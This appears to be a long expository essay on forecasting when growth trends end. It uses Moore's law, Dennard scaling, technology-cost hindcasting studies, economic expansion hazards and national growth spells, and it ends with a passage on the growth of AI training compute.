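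People also choose cases because their age is striking. In 1996 Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, and forecast with 95% confidence that they would win it between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. The rule had given them a 10% chance of winning that soon, compared with 26% if every club had the same chance each year, according to Caves. Only the Cubs had waited longer, and a long wait makes such a question interesting. If all clubs have equal chances, the longest wait is largely bad luck, and the median further wait is about 20 years, not the 79 that Gott's rule gives. Someone who picks the longest-running of many trends as an example of a reliable one may likewise overestimate how long it will last.

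A wobble is different because it can be a sign that the trend is ending. Suppose that 10% of trends end in any given year, that every trend wobbles in its last year, and that the others wobble by chance one year in five. Out of 100 trends, ten will wobble because they are ending and 18 will wobble and recover. A forecaster prompted by a wobble should put the chance that the trend is ending at 10 in 28, or 36%. Gott's rule gives a ten-year-old trend only a 9% chance of ending within a year, which is too low here. But anyone who treats every wobble as the end will be wrong in 18 cases out of 28.

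Forecasters can make this second mistake even when the trend hasn't wobbled. Alexander describes how the United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and how official forecasters kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power. He thinks the birth rate may finally have levelled off in South Korea, but the earlier forecasts were still wrong. Gott's rule would have been a useful check on them, because under it a trend that has lasted a decade is unlikely to end in any particular year.

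A wobble can also mislead a forecaster about when a trend started. Suppose a trend runs for 30 years, falters, and returns to its old rate a year later. A forecaster who counts the wobble as the last change of slope will treat the trend as one year old and give it a 20% chance of lasting four more years, while one who ignores the wobble will treat it as 31 years old and give it an 89% chance.

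## How long technology laws and other growth trends have lasted

A forecaster would learn more from a list of finished trends than from the age of one unfinished trend, as long as every entry uses the same definition of an ending. Here a trend ends when its growth rate, measured in doublings per year, falls to half its earlier value or less and stays there. For example, a trend of doubling every year ends when doubling starts to take two years, as happened around 1975 to the growth that Gordon Moore had described in 1965.

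### Moore's law

Moore's 1965 argument was about cost. A manufacturer pays roughly the same to process a silicon wafer however many components each chip holds, so adding components makes each one cheaper. But a chip with more components is more likely to contain a random defect that ruins it. So in any given year, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore estimated this number for several years, starting in 1959, and found that it doubled annually. He extrapolated this trend from about 64 components in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975.

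The forecast came true. In 1975 Moore attributed the growth to three sources: larger chips, finer lines, and clever layouts that wasted less of the chip's surface. He thought the layouts had contributed the most, and he expected that gain to run out. The industry was about to introduce a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, that would leave almost no wasted space. Moore therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two by about 1980. Charge-coupled memories then failed because they were too sensitive to natural background radiation, and growth slowed almost immediately. Moore predicted the new rate correctly but not when it would begin, even though he knew which products the industry was developing.

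Growth was still close to the second rate in 2023, according to Our World in Data, despite repeated predictions that it would soon stop. The number of components per chip has therefore followed two trends, one that lasted 16 years and one that had lasted 48 years by 2023.

The phrase "Moore's law" has also covered other claims. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, used it in a general publication in 1977, alongside a copy of Moore's 1975 graph. Moore had plotted only chips that came close to the limit of what factories could make, and had left a gap between 1965 and 1968 because no product did. Noyce did not mention this, so readers saw what looked like an unbroken record for all chips. People later applied the law to the density of memory chips, which doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and to the number of transistors in a processor. In a popular version,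 computer speed doubles every 18 months. Because people keep redefining the law to suit the current industry, it can appear to last longer than any one trend it describes. Chip makers also planned their products around the law, which helped make it come true.

Computation per dollar gives a much longer series. The inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted it from about 1900 through five stages of technology, which were mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last stage. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite two studies that found computers improved at an increasing rate over such long periods, and conclude that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of about 50 years or less.

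### Heat, disks, genes and solar modules

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his team at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors while keeping the heat from each square millimetre of chip constant. This method, called Dennard scaling, let engineers raise a processor's clock speed, the rate at which it steps through its operations, each time they made transistors smaller. The clock speed of personal computers rose from 5 megahertz in 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. During the 1990s engineers found that very small transistors leak current and so produce more heat than Dennard's method predicts. Clock speeds levelled off at about 3.5 gigahertz around 2002, because faster chips would have overheated. Heat had ended both Dennard scaling and the growth in clock speed, but transistor counts kept growing. Manufacturers began using the added transistors to put several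 processors on each chip.

| Trend | Years | Length | Time to double or halve | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, original rate | 1959–1975 | 16 years | 1 year | Ended when layouts had little waste left to remove |
| Components per chip, later rate | 1975–2023 | at least 48 years | 2 years | Running in 2023 |
| Dennard scaling | 1974–about 2002 | about 28 years | Heat per area constant | Ended because small transistors leak current |
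| Processor clock speed | 1981–2002 | 21 years | 2.2 years | Ended because of heat |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour | 1946–2009 | at least 63 years | 1.6 years | Running in 2009 |
| Cost of disk storage | 20 years of data | | 1.2 years | Average over the data |
| Cost of gene sequencing | 13 years of data | | 10 months | Average over the data |
| Price of solar modules | 1956–2013 | at least 57 years | 5 years | Running in 2013 |

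The figure for computations per kilowatt-hour is Koomey's law, which Jonathan Koomey and colleagues published in 2011. The last three rows use Farmer and Lafond's data. Their disk figures track cost, while Kryder's law, the best-known rule about disks, is about how densely a disk stores data. The cost of gene sequencing fell faster than that of any other technology they studied, but the typical year-to-year fluctuation in the rate was almost as large as the average rate, so a straight line describes the fall poorly.

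The measured age of the solar module trend depends heavily on how an ending is defined. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. The price fell by about 17% a year until 1980 and by about 10% a year after that. On a logarithmic plot, the later slope is 54% of the earlier one, so the slowdown narrowly fails to count as an ending. If the definition included slightly smaller slowdowns, the trend would have been 33 years old in 2013 instead of 57. The price also rose for a few years in the 2000s because materials became more expensive. The criterion requires a slower rate to persist so that temporary interruptions like this one don't count as endings.

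Leaving out disks and sequencing, the table contains three endings in about 230 combined years of growth. If every trend had the same constant chance of ending each year, the best estimate of that chance would be about 1.3%, giving a median lifetime of more than fifty years. This lifetime is only a rough estimate, because clock speed and Dennard scaling ended for the same reason and several of the trends depend on the same chips. It is also far too long for trends in general.

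Technology laws become famous partly because they last. A trend that breaks after three years rarely gets a name, while Koomey's law had 63 years of data behind it when it was published. A list of named laws therefore leaves out most short-lived trends and overstates how long a typical trend lasts. A forecaster should not assume that a five-year-old trend belongs in the same group as Moore's law, because it has not yet lasted nearly as long.

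### Gott's rule in the year of each law

The table applies Gott's rule to each law as of the year it was published or popularised. The rule gives a 50% chance that a trend will continue for between a third and three times its current age.

| Law | Year of forecast | Age counted from | Median end | 50% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's original rate | 1965 | 1959 | 1971 | 1967–1983 | Ended in 1975 |
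| Moore's law | 1977 | 1959 | 1995 | 1983–2031 | Running in 2023 |
| Moore's law | 1977 | 1975 | 1979 | 1977–1983 | Running in 2023 |
| Koomey's law | 2011 | 1946 | 2076 | 2033–2206 | Too early to judge |

The rule did well in 1965. It gave a 38% chance that the original rate would last the ten years Moore forecast, and growth slowed just as those ten years ended. The result for 1977 depends on the starting date. Counting from the first chips gives the trend a 28% chance of lasting until 2023, and the interval extends to 2031. Counting from the change of slope gives it a 4% chance. The second starting date is consistent with treating a change of slope as the end of a trend, but 1977 was not a random moment in the new trend's life, because Moore had announced the new rate just as it was starting.

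Gott's rule gives no useful forecast for Dennard scaling in 1974, because Dennard was proposing a method rather than describing an existing trend, so the trend's age was zero. Clock speed never had a well-known law of its own to supply a forecast date. The famous laws cannot show whether Gott's rule is well calibrated, because there are so few of them and the answer for one depends on the choice of starting date.

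### Testing forecasts of technology costs

Researchers can avoid having to date a trend's end by measuring how wrong a forecast would have been if it had simply extended the trend. In this method, called hindcasting, they make a forecast using only the data available at some past date and compare it with what happened later. A trend that broke soon after that date will produce a large error.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, including computer memory, aluminium and beer. Each record covered 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas for predicting cost. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The engineer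 Theodore Wright proposed it for aircraft in 1936. The other four used annual production, combined several factors, or added a delay. A formula that combined Moore's law with Wright's fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

Errors grew at an increasing rate as forecasts extended further ahead. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 0.025 for each additional year. For example, a forecast based on data up to 2009 gave a cost for household solar electricity of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error that would put it anywhere from 3 to 12 cents. The forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range from 0.4 to 11. The typical error was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21. These ranges show the average size of the errors and are not 95% intervals. Errors differed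 about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting formulas.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Devendra Sahal had already pointed out why the two might be hard to tell apart. If cumulative production doubles every two years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then the cost falls by 20% every two years, which is Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow exponentially for almost all the technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used a different statistical method and similarly found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. In most cases, their forecasts were off in the same direction by similar amounts.

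The choice between the laws matters more for predicting how long a trend will last than for these tests. Under Moore's law the cost falls with time, whatever manufacturers do, while under Wright's law it falls as cumulative production grows. If the factories in the example stop expanding and keep producing at their present rate, the next doubling of cumulative production will take about three years instead of two, and the one after that about six. By the end of the first doubling the cost will be falling half as fast as before, so the trend will have ended by the criterion used here without reaching any physical limit. The data contain few technologies whose production fell significantly, so they provide little evidence about which law would hold in that case.

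Farmer and Lafond's study asks how uncertain a forecast should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each year they estimated the rate of change from the previous five yearly changes and then extended it by up to 20 years, which produced 6,391 forecasts. Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. The cost moves by the same average amount every year, but each year also brings a random shock, and later years do not undo it. In the simplest version the average squared error is proportional to

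τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The first term comes from the shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the rate, since a small mistake in the slope leads to a larger mistake the further ahead the forecaster extends the line.

With five yearly changes, the formula gives a squared error of 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error, its square root, is therefore about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. The real errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in the simple model. Farmer and Lafond could match the larger errors by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next year. They found no need to allow separately for breaks in the trends. Their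 data contained several clear breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

The forecasts' average error was consistent with zero up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, although fewer technologies had records long enough to test this. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, describes a 2021 comparison that found the opposite for six energy technologies. Their costs fell faster than predicted by expert forecasts and by forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws.

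Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became steadily more accurate as they used more of the past, up to the 16 yearly changes that they tested in detail. The improvement came from estimating the slope more precisely with more data, not from older trends being harder to break. In the formula, this appears as a second term that shrinks as m grows.

Their fitted formulas imply that a ten-year forecast for a technology with 16 yearly changes on record will typically be off by four or five years' worth of progress. This error is roughly the same for fast- and slow-improving technologies, because those that improve faster also fluctuate more. The chance that ten years will bring less than five years' worth of progress is about 13% for a fast-improving technology and 18% for a slow one. Progress would also fall that short if the trend stopped completely within the first five years. Gott's rule gives a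 16-year-old trend a 24% chance of stopping that soon, and a 30-year-old trend a 14% chance. The technologies were therefore steadier than the rule implies for trends as old as the data, but about as steady as it implies if they had really been improving for around 30 years.

This comparison probably favours the technologies, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones those would be. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. For several decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The length of a record also does not show how long the trend lasted. Many of the records for chemicals stop around 1972 because the data come from a book published that year.

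### Whether economic expansions die of old age

Economists have better records of when trends end. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dates the start and end of every US economic expansion, the period of growth between two recessions, though the growth rate varies within an expansion. Forecasters often claim that an old expansion is "due" for a recession. Diebold and Rudebusch (1990) tested this claim in *A Nonparametric Investigation of Duration Dependence in the American Business Cycle*. Their starting hypothesis was that an expansion's chance of ending does not change with age, and they used methods that do not assume any particular pattern in how that chance might change.

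Diebold, Rudebusch and Sichel (1993), in *Further Evidence on Business-Cycle Duration Dependence*, estimated the hazard of an expansion ending. They had 21 expansions from 1854 to 1938, averaging 26.5 months, and nine from after 1945, averaging 49.9 months. The last expansion was still under way in their data, so they counted it as having lasted at least 90 months. They tested whether a hazard that changes with age fitted the lengths significantly better than a constant one.

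Before the war, an expansion's hazard rose steeply with age. In one version of the model, its chance of ending in a given month was about 3% at age 12 months and 23% at 48 months. If the true hazard were constant, a slope that steep would be very unlikely (p = 0.001). Expansions in France, Germany and Britain before the war showed the same pattern. After the war, the hazard for American expansions was nearly flat. It rose from about 2% a month after one year to about 3% after eight, an increase that was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The hazard for recessions did not clearly depend on age before the war, but afterwards it rose from 7% to 29% a month within a year.

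Under Gott's rule, an eight-year-old expansion should be one eighth as likely to end in a given month as a one-year-old expansion. The postwar estimates suggest instead that the risk rises slightly with age. Nine expansions are too few to rule out a modest change in either direction, but they would be hard to reconcile with an eightfold fall.

Rudebusch (2016), in *Will the Economic Recovery Die of Old Age?*, repeated the analysis when the expansion that began in June 2009 was six and a half years old. Using a distribution in which the hazard can rise or fall with age, he again found that it was almost constant in the postwar period. A 50-month-old expansion had a 2% chance of ending in the next month and about a 23% chance of ending within a year, and the chances were practically the same for an 80-month-old one. He attributes the change since the war partly to the growth of services, which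 have no inventories to overstock, and even more to government efforts to prevent recessions. Diebold (2016), in *Hazard Functions for U.S. Expansions*, agreed but stressed that the reassuring result holds only for the postwar period.

The expansion ended in February 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States. Its chance of lasting those four extra years had been 35% at Rudebusch's rate and 63% under Gott's rule. The pandemic had nothing to do with the expansion's age, as expected from a flat hazard.

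The change in the hazard is a reason not to assume that all trends have the same relationship between age and survival. Before the war, expansions became more likely to end as they aged, but after it, expansions in the same country were about equally likely to end at any age. A forecaster in 1946 who relied on the previous 90 years of data, the best evidence available, would have concluded that old expansions were fragile and misjudged the ones that followed.

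### Spells of rapid national growth

A few countries have grown so fast that economists have expected them to catch up with the richest ones. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Pritchett and Summers asked how long such growth lasts, because many forecasts assumed that China and India would keep growing at close to their recent rates. For example, an Australian government paper projected annual growth of 7% for China and 6.75% for India until 2025 (East Asia Forum, *Asiaphoria or asiaphobia*, 2014).

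Pritchett and Summers first compared each country's growth in income per person in one decade with its growth in the next. Across 66 to 142 countries, the correlation between neighbouring decades was between 0.24 and 0.36. Between decades twenty years apart, it was close to zero. A country's growth rate in one decade explained at most 13% of the differences in growth between countries in the next. Their estimates imply that a country growing three percentage points faster than average can expect to grow only about one point faster than average ten years later. When they left out China and India and allowed for size, growth was less persistent in large economies.

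They then looked at whole spells of growth, using a method that finds the years that best divide a country's history into periods with different growth rates. It allows no period shorter than eight years and ignores small changes. It identified 28 periods of growth above 6% a year, seven of which were still under way when the data ended in 2010. The median length was nine years, only one year above the method's minimum, so the true median may well be shorter. Of the 21 completed periods, 19 ended in slower growth, and the typical growth rate afterwards was 2.1%, close to the world average. The slowdowns were usually abrupt, with a median drop of 4.65 percentage points.

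Their list can also be used to test whether age predicts survival, though they do not do this. Korea and China each had two consecutive periods above 6%, and joining each pair leaves 26 spells that had lasted at least eight years. Gott's rule gives an eight-year-old spell an even chance of reaching sixteen. In this list, the chance was about 21%, after allowing for spells still under way. Seventeen spells ended within fifteen years, and three are known to have lasted longer. Those three, in Korea, Taiwan and China, each lasted at least 29 years.

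The hazard of a spell ending seems to have been high at first and much lower later, as it would be in a mixture of many fragile booms and a few economies that had found a durable way to grow. The broad Lindy effect would then hold for the group, but the rule that a thing will last as long again would give the wrong odds for a young spell. The evidence for the later part comes from three neighbouring economies with related policies, so the pattern could just as well be specific to East Asia. By 2010 China's spell was the longest on record, at 33 years, so no completed spell could show what happens at that age.

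Pritchett and Summers calculated that a typical slowdown would cut China's growth from 8.6% a year to about 4%. They argued that its authoritarian government and officials' wide discretion over businesses made a sudden drop more likely, but did not claim that a collapse was inevitable. On official figures, China's income per person then grew by between 5% and 6% a year in the decade to 2023. Growth had slowed as they expected, but less than in the typical case, and by the half-rate criterion the trend had not clearly ended.

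## Forecasting the end of a trend from physical and economic limits

A forecaster with no finished trend for comparison, such as someone judging China's boom in 2010, can instead look for what will eventually stop the growth and estimate how far away that limit is. This works only if the forecaster identifies the limit correctly, which engineers and officials have often failed to do.

### Physics, engineering designs and money

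Some ceilings come from the laws of physics. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this bound, now named after him, in 1961. Cooling the computer lowers the bound, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the computer saves. A computer that never erased anything would not be subject to the bound, but nobody has built a practical one.

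Trends seldom get close to physical limits. According to SpaceNews, the electrical engineer James Meindl thought no device would ever operate near the energy bound, because designers would run into other limits first. He expected economics to end progress in silicon chips.

Other limits apply only to a particular design. Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, calculated how small the standard type of transistor could get. In this design, a voltage on an electrode called the gate lets current flow through a channel in the silicon beneath it, and a thin film of silicon dioxide insulates the gate from the channel. At each end of the channel is a zone without mobile charges. If the channel is so short that the two zones meet, current flows even when the gate is off. Engineers can shrink the zones by adding impurity atoms to the silicon, but the gate then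 needs a stronger electric field to switch the transistor on, and too strong a field destroys the film. The film's strength therefore limits how short the channel can be. For a two-volt circuit, the paper gives minimum channel lengths of 0.24 and 0.41 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) for its two transistors. The smallest transistors of the day were about ten times as long.

Charging this tiny circuit once would still have used about 470,000 times the Landauer energy, so the design would reach its limit long before physics ruled out further improvement. Hoeneisen and Mead noted that their limits applied only to flat silicon transistors with a silicon dioxide film, "as we know them today".

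Growth can also end because money or customers run out. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that a piece of factory equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968, and he expected to pay $12 million within a couple of years of writing. Sales could not keep up with such costs forever. Chips made up about 0.1% of the world's economic output in 1986. If their sales kept growing at the same rate, their share would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. Moore concluded that money would increasingly determine the pace of technical progress.

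Engineers can get around a design limit by changing the design. A shortage of money can ease if people find a new use for the product or a government pays, as the United States did with $52 billion for its chip industry. Nobody can get around a law of physics, but the law may restrict something narrower than the quantity people care about. Before using any limit to make a forecast, a forecaster should ask which assumptions it depends on and whether anyone has a reason to change them.

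### How long until the ceiling

The time left before a trend reaches its ceiling is the logarithm of the headroom divided by the growth rate. For a quantity that grows by a factor of g every year and has headroom H, this means

years to the ceiling = ln(H)/ln(g).

A quantity that quadruples every year and can still grow a thousandfold can keep growing at that rate for ln(1,000)/ln(4), or 5.0, years. One that doubles every two years grows by a factor of about 1.41 a year and would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold.

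| Growth | 100-fold headroom | 1,000-fold headroom | 10,000-fold headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| Doubling every year | 6.6 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| Doubling every two years | 13 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| 10% a year | 48 years | 72 years | 97 years |

Engineers often know a ceiling only to within a factor of ten. A tenfold error moves the forecast end date by 1.7 years for the fastest trend in the table, by 6.6 years for a trend that doubles every two years, and by 24 years for one that grows 10% a year. Measured in years, limits therefore predict the end of fast trends much more precisely than the end of slow ones. As a share of the time remaining, however, the error is the same at any growth rate. Mistaking 100-fold headroom for 1,000-fold headroom always makes the forecast 50% too long.

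The growth rate can change too. Hoeneisen and Mead estimated that a chip could eventually hold about a thousand times as many transistors as in 1972. Since the number was doubling every year, they expected chips to reach the limit within a decade. In 1975 the doubling time lengthened to two years. The remaining seven doublings would then have taken until 1989, even if their estimate of the limit was exactly right.

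Growth usually slows before it reaches a ceiling. In the simplest S-shaped curve, the growth rate is proportional to the unused share of the ceiling, so it falls to half its original value when the quantity reaches half the ceiling. This takes ln(H − 1)/ln(g) years, which is nearly the same as the formula's answer when the headroom is large. The formula therefore gives the approximate date when such a trend ends by the half-rate criterion, although the quantity keeps rising slowly for some time afterwards.

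### Announced endings that did not come

By 1997, Intel was selling processors with features 0.35 micrometres wide, and by 2003 it was mass-producing chips with features of 0.09 micrometres, or 90 nanometres. The industry got past Hoeneisen and Mead's limits by changing what they had assumed would stay fixed. They had thought that the silicon dioxide film could not be thinner than 5 nanometres, because electrons would leak through it. Chip makers accepted some leakage and went down to 1.2 nanometres. When the leakage became a serious problem, Intel turned to a different insulator that works in a thicker film. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, reported that the new insulator cut leakage more than a hundredfold in experiments. Engineers also replaced the flat transistor with one whose gate wraps around the silicon on three sides.

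Moore listed several limits of his own in two talks (Moore 1997, 2003, both in *Keynote Transcript*). The table also includes the limit he gave in 1995.

| Limit Moore expected | His reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Insulating films at least 100 nanometres thick | Thinner films would have random holes | 3 nanometres by 1997 |
| Features at least 1 micrometre wide | The wavelength of visible light | 0.35 micrometres by 1997 |
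| Features at least 0.25 micrometres wide | The wavelength of ultraviolet light | 0.09 micrometres by 2003 |
| Conventional optics down to 0.18 micrometres (1995) | Most materials absorb light of shorter wavelengths | 0.09 micrometres by 2003 |
| Conventional transistors for ten more years, plus or minus two (2003) | They might not work below 30 nanometres | Three-sided gates in the newest chips by 2014 |

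The predicted limit on insulating films was wrong because Moore thought atoms landed at random on the silicon, which would leave gaps in a thin film. In fact, chemical forces build the film up one layer at a time. The last forecast in the table correctly predicted the end of conventional transistors, but transistor numbers kept growing because chip makers had a replacement ready. A forecaster who knows when a design will reach its limit still has to consider what might replace it.

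Other engineers made similar mistakes. Chip makers use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, a process called optical lithography. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014), people declared this method finished in 1977 and again in 1986, but the industry was still using it in 2014. Flagello's *Forecasting Optical Lithography* reports that factories now print features one twentieth as wide as the wavelength of the light. *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS* lists earlier claims of barriers at 1 micrometre, 100 nanometres and 10 nanometres, all of which had proved wrong by the time the paper appeared.

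One reason for these errors is that engineers can see only about ten years ahead. Moore wrote in 2006 that he saw no end to the trend, but that he could see only "a decade or so ahead". The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes the Intel engineer Mark Bohr saying that the end of Moore's law is "always 10 years away". Beyond that, nobody has worked out the next steps, and people can easily mistake a lack of plans for a limit. Naming a limit also gives engineers a problem to work on, and the chip industry had a lot of money to spend on overcoming each one.

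The best-known failures outside the chip industry are the repeated forecasts, described by Astral Codex Ten, that solar power and falling birth rates were about to level off. The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts would have been reasonable if solar power had been close to a ceiling. But a source that supplies 1% of a country's electricity and doubles its output every three years will take about 20 years to supply all of it, so saturation would give no reason to expect a slowdown in the first few years.

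The time-to-ceiling formula does not help with birth rates, because a rate that falls by a fixed percentage each year never reaches zero. Forecasters who expect birth rates to settle at a particular level need a reason for choosing that level, such as evidence about how many children people want.

Someone who predicts every year that a trend is about to end can be right at most once. If the trend lasts another ten years, they will have been wrong ten times, even if the trend has a ceiling.

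### Limits that held

Engineers foresaw the heat limit that ended the growth in clock speed. Hoeneisen and Mead wrote in 1972 that heat would limit how fast circuits could switch, but not how small they could be. They calculated that their smallest two-volt circuits, packed closely together and switching ten million times a second, would give off about 0.7 watts per square centimetre. Heat is proportional to the switching rate, so at 3.5 gigahertz, the speed at which processors eventually levelled off, the same circuits would give off about 250 watts per square centimetre.

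When commercial chips had features about 2 micrometres wide, a National Academies report already called heat removal a serious problem. If engineers shrink a transistor without lowering its voltage, the heat per unit area rises with the cube of the shrinkage, so halving every dimension multiplies it by eight. In 1997 Moore did a similar calculation for a processor two generations ahead, which would switch five times as fast, have four times the capacitance per unit area, and be twice as large. At the same voltage, its power would rise from 10 watts to 400. Keeping it at 10 watts would mean cutting the voltage from 3.3 volts to about half a volt, and Moore thought distributing power accurately at that voltage would be very difficult.

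In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, gave another warning with a graph comparing the heat from processors with that from a nuclear reactor and the surface of the sun. Even so, in April 2002 Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, forecast processors running at 30 gigahertz by 2010. Intel reached 3.8 gigahertz in November 2004, and speeds stalled there. Semiconductor Engineering noted in 2014 that standard commercial processors had still not doubled that speed.

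This limit held partly because the usual way of avoiding it was running out too. Chip makers had controlled heat by lowering the voltage, but a digital circuit needs at least a few hundred millivolts for its signals to stand out from electrical noise. Engineers could calculate how much room remained for lowering the voltage, as they could for improving chip layouts, a source of gains that Moore had correctly expected to run out. The limits Moore got wrong mostly rested on his judgement of what seemed possible, so a calculation that covers the known ways round a limit deserves more trust than one that covers only the present design.

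Moore's economic forecast also held up, although the slowdown came sooner than his ceiling implied. He thought it would be surprising if chips ever made up much more than 1% of world output. The Chip Letter estimates that they made up about a quarter of 1% in 2023. Their share had therefore grown by about 2.5% a year since 1986, compared with more than 12% a year in the trend he plotted. He was less accurate about costs. He had once thought that nobody could afford a billion-dollar factory, but by 1997 large ones cost over two billion. According to The Chip Letter, a single new lithography machine reportedly costs $275 million.

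Growth in transistor counts may also have begun to slow. In 1997 Moore relayed a colleague's estimate that the industry would "run out of gas" in 2017. In 2023 Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said that doubling was taking closer to three years than two. A slowdown of a third is not an ending by the half-rate criterion, but it suggests that the 1997 estimate was useful. Articles about failed predictions seldom include useful warnings like this one, so the record probably makes forecasts based on limits look less reliable than they are.

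### Combining a ceiling with the trend's age

A forecaster who has estimated a ceiling can also use the trend's age, because a ceiling is only one of the things that might end it. A war or a change in the law could stop the growth first. Suppose that these other causes are independent of the ceiling. To last another y years, the trend must escape both, so the probabilities multiply:

chance of y more years = t/(t + y) × chance that the ceiling is more than y years away,

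where t is the trend's age and the first factor is Gott's rule.

Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for ten years, and engineers think it has room for between three and nine more doublings, with every point in that range equally likely. The chance that the ceiling is more than four years away is then five in six, or 83%. Gott's rule gives a 71% chance that the trend will last four more years, and multiplying the two chances gives 60%. The last column of the table corrects this product, as explained below.

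| Further years | Age alone | Ceiling alone | Product | Product with half the age-based hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 100% | 83% | 91% |
| 4 | 71% | 83% | 60% | 70% |
| 6 | 63% | 50% | 31% | 40% |
| 8 | 56% | 17% | 9% | 12% |

The median remaining lifetime is ten years from age alone, six from the ceiling alone and about 4.6 from the product. The forecast depends mostly on age in the first few years and mostly on the ceiling after that.

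If engineers know exactly where the ceiling is, the forecaster can cut off the tail of the Pareto distribution there. With room for exactly six doublings, which puts the barrier six years ahead, the chance of lasting four more years stays at 71% and the chance of lasting more than six years falls to zero. Rescaling the remaining probabilities, as Caves does after ruling out lifetimes shorter than the present age, would be a mistake here. It would cut the four-year chance to 24%, but the barrier does not make the trend more likely to fail in the next four years. A trend that would otherwise have lasted twenty more years would still last the six years until it reaches the barrier.

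The causes may not be independent. Moore's equipment became more expensive as features got smaller, so technical and financial difficulties tended to arrive together. If trends that escape one cause also tend to escape the other, the true chance of the trend lasting is higher than the product. In the four-year example, that chance is at most 71%, because the trend has to escape both causes, and at least about 55%, because the chances of failing from each cause, 29% and 17%, add up to about 45%.

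A more serious problem is double counting. Gott's rule gives a ten-year-old trend a hazard of 10% a year, which covers everything that might end it, including ceilings nobody has measured. Once the engineers have estimated the ceiling, multiplying the two probabilities counts that risk twice. If they find room for twenty more doublings, for example, the forecast should improve, because there is one less reason to expect an early end. But the product still gives a 71% chance of four more years, the same as Gott's rule alone.

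One solution is to include only causes other than ceilings in the age-based hazard. If ceilings account for half of all endings at every age, the remaining hazard is 5% a year at age ten. This corresponds to a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1/2, so the chance of escaping the other causes for four years is the square root of 10/14, or 85%. Multiplying by the engineers' 83% gives 70%, as in the last column of the table. If ceilings caused every ending, the trend's age would not affect the forecast, which would be 83%.

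How much weight to give a trend's age depends on the kind of trend. All three endings among the technology laws in the previous section came from design limits, though two were due to the same heat problem. By contrast, the American economic expansion that began in 2009 ended because of a pandemic. A forecaster with a good estimate of a chip trend's ceiling should therefore give its age little weight, while records of how long expansions last are more useful for forecasting the end of an economic expansion.

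The calculation so far also assumes that nobody can get past the ceiling. If the ceiling applies only to the present design, the forecaster should include the chance that engineers will replace that design in time. If this chance is one half, and the new design would not reach its own ceiling within eight years, the chance that no ceiling stops the trend in that time rises from 17% to 58%. Multiplying by the probability from Gott's rule then gives 32% instead of 9%. The assumed chance of a replacement affects this forecast more than the correction for double counting does, and it is much harder to estimate. A forecaster can check whether a replacement already works in the laboratory, as the three-sided transistor did when Moore described it in 2003, and whether anyone will pay to put it into production.

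## AI training compute through 2030

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal settings, often billions of numbers, until it does its task well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Most of the figures in this section come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates training compute for thousands of models. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. By the half-rate criterion used above for technology laws, this trend will end if growth falls below about 2.2-fold a year and stays there, so that a doubling takes more than ten months.

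The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ by December 2026, but nobody has publicly confirmed a run of that size. Epoch AI's online summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest run in September 2026, but the summary's figure for the largest data centre was already out of date, so it may have missed a larger run too.

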